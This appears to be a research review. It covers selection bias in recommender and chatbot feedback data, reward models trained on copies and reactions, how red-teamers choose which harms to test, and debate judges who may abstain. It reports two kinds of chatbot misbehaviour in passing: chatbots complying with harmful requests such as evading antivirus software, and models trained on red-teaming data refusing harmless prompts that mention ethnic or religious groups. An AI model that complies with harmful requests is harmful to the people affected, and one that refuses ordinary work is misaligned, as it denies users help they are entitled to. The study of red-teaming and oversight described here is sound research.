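| Basis for the response probabilities | Mean squared error | Ranking score |
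|---|---|---|
| None (all ratings weighted equally) | 1.907 | 0.351 |
| How many songs each listener rated | 1.712 | 0.352 |
| How many listeners rated each song | 1.940 | 0.351 |
| Star value, assuming all values equally common | 1.954 | 0.351 |
| Star value, with true shares from random ratings | 1.055 | 0.351 |

Only the weights based on random ratings came close to the error that Schnabel and colleagues had reported. Weighting by song popularity was slightly worse than not weighting. Saito's own method, which trains a model on predicted ratings that two other models agree on, reduced the error to 1.350 without using random ratings.

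The ranking scores hardly changed, even with the best weights. The correction seems mostly to have lowered predictions that were generally too high, which helps a company estimate how much people will like a song but doesn't help it rank songs. Marlin and Zemel did rank random songs better with models that accounted for people choosing which songs to rate, so the lack of improvement may be specific to this model and these weights.

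Weighting methods are meant to make up for the absence of random ratings, but *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) points out that most earlier studies had used some random test data to estimate response probabilities. It adds that weighting also requires every listener-song pair to have had some chance of a rating, which engineers cannot easily verify.

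*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 methods without using random ratings to estimate response probabilities. For pairs of random songs, one that the listener had rated three stars or more and one rated lower, it measured how often a model scored the first song higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the Yahoo data, the unweighted model got 68.2%, ordinary inverse-propensity weighting 69.0% and a standard doubly robust method 69.6%. The best existing method reached about 70.4%. These gains are small, but the test measures only ranking, so it cannot show whether the predicted ratings were still too high overall.

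Their own method replaces the random sample with an assumption that the unrecorded influences on whether someone rates a song and on how much they like it follow a joint normal distribution. It estimates the correlation between the two from the recorded data. In simulations with a correlation of 0.6, its mean squared error was 1.5, compared with 3.3 to 3.6 for older methods. But the simulated data followed the normal distribution that the method assumes. On the Yahoo songs, where the true distribution is unknown, the method reached about 71%.

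More recent data suggest that a random sample can also correct ratings or behaviour recorded after it. The video app Kuaishou sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared how long the same 12,472 people watched the same 5,486 videos under both conditions. On average they watched 34% of a video's length in the normal feed and 13% when it was inserted at random. The app's recommendations influenced this selection, and watching is not a deliberate rating, but the error again lay mostly in the overall level. Average viewing for each of 38 video categories was off by 19 percentage points, or by 5 after the researchers removed the difference in level.

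They then calculated a correction for each category from nine days of random insertions and applied it to normal viewing over the next eight days. The corrected averages were off by 2.5 points, compared with 5.3 points when every category got the same correction. The test covered only people who returned and videos that were still in use. It also lasted only eight days, so the corrections may not work after a year.

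## Reward models corrected for optional feedback

Yahoo's records showed which songs a listener had not rated. Chatbot developers also log actions such as copying or sharing an answer, but these logs don't distinguish missing feedback from negative feedback. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have read it, got what they needed and closed the window.

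*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on such logs. The data are easy to collect because people copy answers for their own purposes and don't have to be interrupted for a rating.

### Three groups behind one silence

Let Y be 1 if a user is satisfied with an answer, and let A be 1 if they are inclined to act, meaning that they would copy the answer if it satisfied them. The log records only the product:

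copy = Y × A

Users may leave an answer uncopied because it didn't satisfy them, because they weren't inclined to copy it, or for both reasons. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that people often copy good factual answers into documents but rarely copy a friendly conversation, even one they enjoyed. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 factual answers, of which 25% satisfy the user, and 1,000 conversational replies, of which 80% do. Suppose also that users are inclined to copy 80% of the factual answers and 25% of the conversational replies.

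| Group | Copied? | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, inclined to copy | Yes | 200 | 200 |
| Satisfied, not inclined to copy | No | 50 | 600 |
| Dissatisfied, inclined to copy a good answer | No | 600 | 50 |
| Dissatisfied, not inclined to copy | No | 150 | 150 |

A developer who counts every uncopied answer as bad would conclude that both kinds of answer satisfy users 20% of the time. Many standard methods for data with some known positives and no known negatives assume that all good answers are equally likely to be copied. These methods would raise both estimates by the same factor, leaving them equal.

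Inverse-propensity weighting would give the right totals if the developer knew how inclined people were to copy. Each copied conversational reply would count as 1/0.25 = 4 and each copied factual answer as 1/0.80 = 1.25, giving totals of 800 and 250. But the log does not record A, so the developer cannot directly count how often people were inclined to act.

### Dividing up the uncopied answers

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks on top of the same frozen language model. For each prompt and answer, one estimates the probability s that the user is satisfied, and the other the probability a that the user is inclined to act. A copied answer can belong only to the top group in the table. For an uncopied one, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each remaining group:

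satisfied, not inclined: s(1 − a) / (1 − sa)

dissatisfied, inclined: (1 − s)a / (1 − sa)

dissatisfied, not inclined: (1 − s)(1 − a) / (1 − sa)

With s at 0.8 and a at 0.25, as for the conversational replies, the top line is 0.6/0.8, so there is a 75% chance that the user liked an uncopied reply. The method then trains the satisfaction network as if that reply were 75% good and 25% bad. If w is this target, equal to 1 for every copied answer, the loss is

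satisfaction loss = −(1/N) × Σ [w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

The other network's loss has the same form, but its target is the probability that the user was inclined to act. In each round of training, the program computes the group probabilities from the current values of s and a, then holds them fixed while it adjusts both networks slightly. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

### What the proof of unbiasedness assumes

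Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the satisfaction loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. In the example, 20% of the conversational replies have a target of 1 and 80% have a target of 0.75, so the average target is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, the true satisfaction rate. The proof is sound, but the 0.75 was calculated from s and a, and the method is meant to estimate s.

Suppose the networks start with the two values reversed, at 0.25 for satisfaction and 0.8 for action. The target for an uncopied reply is then 0.0625, and the average target is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Training therefore leaves the wrong estimate where it is. The same happens with any pair of values whose product equals the copy rate, because the average target is then

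sa + (1 − sa) × s(1 − a) / (1 − sa) = s

The final estimates depend on the starting estimates. If each round moved the estimates all the way to their average targets, starting at 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.3 for action would lead to about 0.89 and 0.22. Starting at 0.3 and 0.9 would lead to about 0.22 and 0.89, and starting at 0.5 for both would lead to 0.45 for both. All three results fit a copy rate of 20% equally well.

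### What could tell satisfaction from willingness to act

This product also arises elsewhere in statistics, for instance in medical records, where a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may never have been tested. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general". They then prove that it is possible under the strong assumption that each factor follows a logistic curve in the recorded features. Countless pairs of values could produce a single copy rate of 0.2, but only one pair of logistic curves could produce the way copy rates change with, say, an answer's length and topic.

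Even then, the data alone can't establish which curve describes satisfaction and which describes copying. To tell them apart, Furmańczyk and colleagues add the condition that the coefficients for the true label are larger in total than those for the chance of labelling. For chatbots, this would mean that satisfaction varies more with the recorded features than copying does. That could easily be false, since people copy code and facts far more than small talk.

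Other researchers treat the two factors differently during training. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) keeps both assumptions. In each round, it also selects the unlabeled items most likely to be positive and uses them to estimate the chance of labelling. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) uses a simpler model, with fewer features, for the chance of labelling. Its classifier starts by treating every unlabeled item as negative, so the two models have different starting points.

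ImplicitRM has no such safeguard. Its networks share the same structure and input, and they are too flexible for the result for logistic curves to apply. The formulas are also symmetrical, so exchanging the networks' parameters would swap satisfaction and action while giving exactly the same fit to the copies. The published algorithm lists the action indicator as an input, but no step uses it, and a real log would not contain it.

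The frozen language model underneath may help, because it was already trained as a reward model and so probably represents answer quality clearly. But both networks receive that information. Wang, Yang and colleagues also stop training early when results no longer improve, and do not specify whether they use true labels to decide when to stop. If they do, they could be using those labels to pick the right network, but a developer with only a log of copies would not have them.

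### Tests with simulated copying

ImplicitRM has been tested only on simulated records of users copying answers, made from three public datasets in which every answer already had a rating. The rating was for helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality as scored by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and the severity of any harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers split each set of ratings at the median into good and bad, then hid some of the good labels, as if satisfied users had not copied those answers. They left the test labels intact.

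The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the overall average. The strongest competing method varies by dataset.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
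| Strongest rival | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The weighting and doubly robust methods did poorly because the researchers had to adapt them by treating uncopied answers as bad. ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout, although SelectMix had a smaller mean absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers were copied and 0.10 when 90% were.

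These tests don't cover the problem shown in the table of factual and conversational answers. In the simulation, the chance of acting depended only on whether the answer was good, and the researchers then hid good labels at random to reach a chosen copy rate. Every good answer in a dataset was therefore equally likely to be copied, whatever its subject. That makes satisfaction much easier to recover. If some kinds of answer are almost always good, their copy rate gives the chance of acting, and dividing every other copy rate by that chance gives satisfaction. The results show that ImplicitRM can find good answers among uncopied ones, but not that it works when people copy some kinds of good answer more than others.

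One of the paper's checks also casts doubt on the size of the gains. To see how much the satisfied but silent users mattered, the researchers set the probability of that group to zero. By the formulas above, every uncopied answer then has a target of zero, so this version should score about the same as the naive method, which treats those answers as bad. Yet its R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.685, against 0.554 for the naive method, and on UltraFeedback the figures were 0.446 and 0.146. Differences in tuning might explain these gaps, but they are several times larger than ImplicitRM's lead over its strongest rivals.

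Wang, Yang and colleagues then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two chatbots by reinforcement learning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the chatbots' answers to harmful requests were safe. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the larger chatbot's share of safe answers was 83.8% with the naive reward model, 90.6% with the best rival and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, a similar test, the shares were 76.5%, 84.1% and 88.3%. The judge counted refusals as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%, and the paper reports no test on harmless requests.

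Copying by real users might not produce this improvement, because satisfying answers and harmless answers are the same in the simulation. A person who asks how to get malware past antivirus software and receives working instructions is likely to copy them. Liu, Zhang and Choi found something similar in real conversations, where some users praised chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused.

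### A reward model trained on real reactions

Meta has trained a reward model on optional feedback from real users, though without ImplicitRM's correction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether someone will give a "love" reaction to an answer from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta trained it on a million conversations, a tenth of which had such a reaction.

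The highest-scoring answers were often warm and empathetic, and many were farewells. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone. Users may like warm farewells more than other messages, or they may be more likely to press a button when a conversation ends. A model that predicts reactions learns the product of how much users like a message and how likely they are to press a button, so its scores cannot show which explanation is right.

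### When the feedback itself is wrong

ImplicitRM assumes that everyone who copies an answer likes it. But people also click by accident, or copy a faulty answer to show it to a colleague. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026), which shares several authors with ImplicitRM, tries to correct for wrong and missing feedback together. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) had already combined these corrections for recommender systems.

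CausalRM replaces the ordinary loss with one that models how errors arise and reduces to the ordinary loss when there are none. It then estimates how likely a user was to give feedback on each answer and gives more weight to feedback that was less likely, much as Schnabel and colleagues did for song ratings. Wang, Pan and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These gains are probably relative to an uncorrected reward model, as in the ImplicitRM paper. Comparing the two papers' gains does not show which method is better unless both used the same chatbots and baselines.

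The weights may not remove the selection bias that CausalRM is meant to address, in which people respond most when they feel strongly. If users who dislike an answer are more likely to click than users who like it, a weight based on the answer's overall click rate multiplies both kinds of click by the same number, so dislikes remain overrepresented. Weighting by difficulty failed for the same reason when overseers avoided bad answers.

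A loss that allows for errors works as follows. Let μ be the chance that a satisfied user leaves a negative record, and ν the chance that a dissatisfied user leaves a positive one. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the true label is good and ℓ₀ the loss if it is bad. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give these corrected losses:

positive record: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

negative record: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

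Treating silence as dissatisfaction is an error of this kind, with ν equal to 0 and μ equal to 1 − a. For the conversational replies, μ is 0.75, so the loss is 4ℓ₁ − 3ℓ₀ for a copied reply and ℓ₀ for an uncopied one. Satisfied users copy a quarter of the time, so their average loss is 0.25 × (4ℓ₁ − 3ℓ₀) + 0.75ℓ₀ = ℓ₁, which is the correct loss for a satisfied user. The ℓ₀ terms would not cancel if μ were wrong.

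Pan and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote ImplicitRM, acknowledge that these error rates are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". A satisfied user who stays silent is one source of such errors, so ImplicitRM has the same difficulty. CleanRM deals with it by reserving 5% of the training data, for which it has correct labels. It estimates μ and ν for each answer, uses them to reconstruct the true preferences, and adjusts the estimates until the reconstructed preferences match the correct labels on similar answers.

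On the same three datasets, with artificial errors added, CleanRM reached an R² of 0.343 on HelpSteer, 0.483 on UltraFeedback and 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best method without correct labels reached 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769. Every answer in these tests had a recorded label, so they did not measure how well CleanRM handles missing feedback.

Pan and colleagues suggest that companies could get correct labels through "targeted expert auditing" or by having several people label the same answer. But if experts audit mainly the answers that look suspicious, the labels will be correct but unrepresentative.

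### A random audit of real users

A company could settle the matter for its own chatbot by recruiting users who agree in advance to judge answers chosen at random from their own conversations. It should sample copied and uncopied answers separately, and do the same for different kinds of conversation. If it audited 100 uncopied answers of each kind from the earlier example, it should find about 75 satisfied users for the conversational replies and 6 for the factual answers, although both kinds are copied at the same rate.

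The company could then calculate the satisfaction rate directly. If everyone who copied a conversational reply was satisfied, the estimate would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Dividing the copy rate of 0.2 by 0.8 would give the chance that a satisfied user copies a reply, 0.25. Auditing some copied replies would show whether the users who copied them were satisfied.

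The audit could also test ImplicitRM. The company would train it on copies alone, then compare its estimated probability that each silent user was satisfied with that user's answer in the audit. If the probabilities were right on average but wrong for particular subjects, the reward model would still favour the subjects that people tend to copy. The company could use some of the audit answers to correct the estimates, as CleanRM does, and keep the rest for testing.

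Panel members are volunteers, so they may be more patient or more interested in AI than other users. But they would not choose which answers to judge, so the audit would fairly measure what they think of answers they would otherwise leave unrated. Comparing their copy rates with other users' would give some idea of how different the two groups are, though groups with the same copy rate could still differ in satisfaction.

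## Red-teamers who pick which harms to test

In November 2021, Anthropic began paying people to provoke its chatbots into misbehaving. These red-teamers start conversations to find faults, whereas people who copy or rate an answer are usually reacting to a conversation they wanted to have anyway. The subjects red-teamers choose therefore determine which faults anyone looks for.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, report that 324 American crowdworkers had made 38,961 attempts at red-teaming a chatbot by June 2022. The researchers asked them to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They gave a few example topics but did not define harm, and they encouraged workers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, so nobody had to raise a subject they found upsetting.

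About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attempts. They averaged more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The attempts were at least as concentrated as if 77 equally active people had made them all, based on dividing 1 by the sum of each worker's squared share of the attempts.

The pay structure encouraged red-teamers to repeat themselves. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so people who worked faster earned more per hour. Like the annotators who earned as much for a guess as for a careful label, they had little financial reason to put in more effort. Some sent the same request repeatedly with a word or two changed.

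Reviewers later tagged the topics of 1,000 attempts. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were less common. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the chatbots were trained partly on Python programs. The researchers had considered mentioning code in the instructions but left it out to encourage creativity. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

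Readers cannot tell from the records why a topic is rare. Workers may not have thought of self-harm, or they may have decided against testing it. The annotators who sorted financial complaints entered a 0 when they skipped one, but red-teamers record nothing when they avoid a topic.

### How the chosen topics entered training

At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a reward model on about 42,000 of these comparisons, along with 44,000 from conversations in which workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. The researchers dropped comparisons with only the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight. If nₖ of the n comparisons concern topic k, and Lₖ is the average loss on that topic, then

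training loss = Σ (nₖ / n) × Lₖ

Each topic therefore influences training in proportion to its share of the comparisons. Hundreds of near-identical requests for insults are each counted separately, and a topic that nobody raised has no influence.

Anthropic then used the reward model to train chatbots, and the crowdworkers tested them. The worst answers from larger chatbots were less harmful, according to the reward model's scores, but the workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues assigned chatbots to workers at random, which helps make the comparison fair, but the workers still chose the topics, so the improvement may not extend to subjects they avoided.

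Anthropic later collected many more comparisons for helpfulness, so red-teaming comparisons make up only about a quarter of the public HH-RLHF dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this dataset to study prompts and preferences with a common cause. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the dataset's red-teaming part, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in its helpful part. To see what a model would learn from this, they trained three small, older language models on different versions of the dataset. The table shows how often each model refused harmless requests.

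| Training data | GPT-2 Large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Both parts | 33.7% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Both parts, without prompts that mention identity groups | 23.2% | 17.2% | 21.4% |

After training on both parts, GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for prompts about "young" people and 20% for "older" people. Workers seeking offensive answers had often mentioned ethnic and religious groups, and the model apparently learned to treat the groups' names as a reason to refuse.

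Removing prompts with identity terms reduced refusals for nearly all the groups tested. However, it also removed some of the safety training, and all three models became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Some of the refusals may have been confusion, since the researchers counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. In 44.5% of the red-teaming conversations they checked by hand, the answer that counted as less harmful was one where the chatbot had failed to respond usefully.

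### Assigning the harms at random

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method that takes much of the choice away from the tester. Its 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. For each conversation, software randomly picked a safety rule to break, how hard to push, and a purpose such as entertainment or finding information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the software also picked a target group by race, gender or both. The tester chose the topic within those limits. DeepMind paid testers for their time, so nobody earned more by rushing.

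When designers assign targets to testers, they know how likely each target was to come up, so they can compare failure rates fairly. Weidinger and colleagues found that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. If testers had picked their own targets, the difference could have come from who chose which group and how hard they tried.

Random assignment also means that people often test for harms to groups they do not belong to. This seems to have had little effect on their success. Testers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts aimed at their own group and 29% of those aimed at another, a difference that could easily be chance. Who judged the finished conversations mattered more. Members of the target group found hate speech in 50% of them and outsiders in 41%.

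To compare STAR with earlier work, the researchers sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources and sorted them by similarity into 20 clusters. Besides STAR, the sources were Anthropic's data, a three-day public contest in August 2023 at the hacker convention DEF CON, and conversations that ordinary users flagged in 2023 because a chatbot had behaved badly. The table shows seven of the clusters.

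| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| Refusals and AI training | 128 | 682 | 35 | 347 |
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Racism | 75 | 80 | 645 | 54 |
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Personal and financial data | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
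| All 20 clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

Advice and recommendations made up 30% of what users flagged but at most 1.3% of any red-teaming dataset. The overlap between two datasets can be measured from 0% to 100% by taking the smaller of their shares in each cluster and adding these up. By this measure, the overlap with users' flags was 30% for Anthropic's data, 31% for STAR and 45% for DEF CON. Random assignment therefore came no closer than free choice to the problems that users reported.

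STAR's conversations were the most concentrated, with 56% in its three largest clusters, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON. But STAR's designers meant to focus on race, gender and medicine, whereas Anthropic's workers had drifted towards their favourite subjects.

When designers assign harms to testers, the designers can leave some out too. STAR has no conversations in the cluster for images and software, partly because its testers could not upload files. Any harm outside the designers' rules had no chance of being tested, which violates the positivity condition just as it would if every tester had avoided that harm.

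The designers may also have much in common. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had built or reused red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 19 concentrated on single prompts, although some harms emerge only over a longer exchange. Ten had reused other people's datasets, and so had also adopted the original designers' decisions about what to include.

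Users choose what to flag, so their flags are not a neutral standard. Someone who wants help with a crime and gets it has no reason to flag the conversation, which probably explains why only 13 flagged conversations fell into the cluster for malicious acts. Many flags may concern advice that was useless but not harmful. A red team also has good reason to test rare but serious harms more than their frequency would suggest. Still, 954 flags in one cluster justify testing it more than 20 times.

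### How the wording of instructions changes the results

Designers also influence a test by how they word its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some instructions were a single sentence, while others exceeded 500 words. Some asked for any bad behaviour, as Anthropic's had, and others named one kind of risk and listed its subcategories.

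The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions. Each version asked for psychological harm, physical harm or harm to people's autonomy, at one of three levels of detail. An AI agent followed each version in 100 attempts against each of five chatbots. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

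| Instructions | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Name a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |

Naming a specific harm instead of a broad area had different effects depending on the kind of harm. It raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%, but lowered it for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5% and for autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of chatbot by about 1.31. Readers therefore cannot tell from a chatbot's failure rate alone how much of it is due to the chatbot and how much is due to what the testers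 had to look for.

The findings about examples and definitions are less certain than those about detail. There were only five original sets of instructions, and each either had these features or did not, so some other difference between the sets could explain the results. The researchers still found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model as the attacker.

The testers were AI agents, which is a bigger limitation for studying choice. An agent does not avoid a topic because of a bad memory or reuse a request to earn more per hour. The experiment measured how often the agents succeeded at harms they were told to pursue, so it cannot show which harms people would pick after reading the same words. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations cannot replace research with human participants.

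### Harms that nobody listed

A list of harms can include only those its designers have thought of. Reviewers who tagged Anthropic's conversations had 20 tags and still often used "Other". The red-team workers had raised some subjects that surprised the researchers, including animal abuse and subtle forms of misinformation.

People targeted by a stereotype may also know about harms that outsiders overlook. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who are often stereotyped as inferior to graduates of leading universities in Seoul. STAR would not have assigned this target, because its list of groups covered only race and gender. The participants drew on their own experience. For example, one had worked as a private tutor and had heard that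 parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show how many of those 52 successes depended on personal experience. The researchers also chose the stereotype and let participants choose the situations, which is closer to STAR's arrangement of a fixed harm and a free choice of topic than to Anthropic's.

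### Why testers may need to refuse

Anthropic let workers choose their topics mainly to protect them. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming has a risk that content moderation lacks, because red-teamers help create the disturbing material as well as read it. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers, who all knew they were talking to a machine. They also describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress, though milder ones when the learner communicated only by text.

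Anthropic's wellbeing survey was more reassuring, but it has a selection problem too. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed. The 49 responses came from 15 people who reviewed other workers' conversations. They could skip any conversation that looked unpleasant in a preview, and the survey was optional. People who disliked the work could have skipped the worst conversations, ignored the survey or quit.

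Kim and colleagues assessed 20 people before and after 45 minutes of red-teaming. Afterward, participants were much more distressed and believed that others valued their group less, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves.

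These people had volunteered after a warning about the content, and the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Someone randomly assigned the same task, with no way to refuse it, might well fare worse. The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult task under observation.

Letting red-teamers choose which harms to test protects them, but it leaves the most upsetting subjects with the fewest tests, and a chatbot's failure on some of those subjects would do great harm. Those subjects may also lose the testers best able to recognise a failure, if people with personal experience of a harm are the most likely to avoid testing it.

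*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that some researchers recommend automation to reduce people's exposure to harmful content, but someone still has to check the results. When Feffer and colleagues read a selection of their AI agents' output, they found accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

### Combining assigned and free attempts

Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of harms with open exploration. A simple calculation shows what each part contributes. It assumes a budget of 1,000 attempts, a list of 20 harms, and a chatbot that fails in 10% of attempts on any harm. One harm on the list is unpopular, and testers choosing freely would try it in only 0.5% of attempts, about the share that advice had in Anthropic's data. Another harm is missing from the list, but 1% of free attempts would involve it. With m attempts on a harm, the chance of seeing at least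 one failure is 1 − 0.9ᵐ.

| Design | Chance of finding the unpopular harm | Chance of finding the unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts free | 41% | 65% |
| All 1,000 assigned evenly | 99% | 0% |
| 600 assigned, 400 free | 97% | 34% |

The combined design loses very little coverage of the unpopular harm and keeps a fair chance of finding the unlisted one. If a free attempt finds a new harm, the designers can add it to the list and assign it in the next round, so the chance of missing a harm altogether falls over time. A team that already has a thorough list may need fewer free attempts. Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving experts the assigned instructions as a starting point, since strict instructions could prevent them from using what they know.

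Attempts at assigned harms need to be analyzed separately from attempts at harms the testers chose. Assigned attempts can give a failure rate for each harm. The failure rate for freely chosen attempts depends on what testers felt like trying, so those attempts are mainly useful for discovery.

Reweighting old data is a poor substitute for assigning new attempts. To give advice the same share of Anthropic's data as it had among users' flags, each of the 20 advice conversations would need about 57 times its current weight. Those 20 would then make up 30% of the total, so one worker's odd judgement could have a large effect on training. Reweighting would not help with malicious code at all, because the data has no conversations about it.

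Assigned testers still need the right to refuse. The organiser can offer the harm to someone else and record the refusal, which makes it possible to measure avoidance in a way that free choice does not. If some testers refuse and others accept, the failure rate will be accurate as long as both groups would have been equally good at finding and recognising failures. If everyone refuses, the organiser will need specialists who are prepared for the material, or AI agents and a few people willing to check their work.

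Recording refusals also carries a privacy risk. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* warns that monitoring red-teamers' wellbeing can become mixed up with workplace surveillance, and a list of the subjects someone will not discuss could reveal a good deal about their past. An organiser could record refusals by topic without names, which would be enough to measure coverage but not to check whether the people who refused differ from those who accepted.

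## Debate judges who may abstain

Red-teamers can usually tell when a chatbot has produced something harmful, but other answers are too hard for an overseer to check unaided, such as a long proof or a claim about a book the overseer has not read. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a less informed judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for training AI systems, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. If lying is harder than exposing a lie, systems trained this way should learn to argue honestly.

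How much debate helps the judge depends on the task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones on nine sets of questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where a single AI argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. When only the debaters could read the source text, judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On most other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone.

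Judges in that study had to choose an answer every time. Judges who may abstain can avoid guessing, but their verdicts then cover only the questions on which they felt sure. Debaters can also aim for an abstention instead of a win.

### Reading comprehension with an abstain option

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate with people in every role. Judges answered questions about short stories by choosing between one right and one wrong answer. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

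Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, usually too little to read the whole story. They always saw short extracts the writers had chosen, and for some questions they also saw the writers' arguments for both answers. They judged once at that stage and again after a round of counter-material, which included counter-arguments if they had already seen arguments. The researchers hired 32 judges from 144 applicants and kept the better half after a pilot, so less capable judges might have used the abstain option differently.

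Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with abstention in the middle. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, while a slightly confident answer earned 30 cents if right and lost 5 cents if wrong. The researchers intended abstaining to be the best choice below 60% confidence. But judges were more confident than expected, and several said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick an answer. The researchers then changed the pay so that abstaining was best below 75% confidence. (The exact break-even points were about 57% and 71%, because the researchers compared strategies at intervals of five percentage points.) They also told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task and that nobody would be disqualified for abstaining often.

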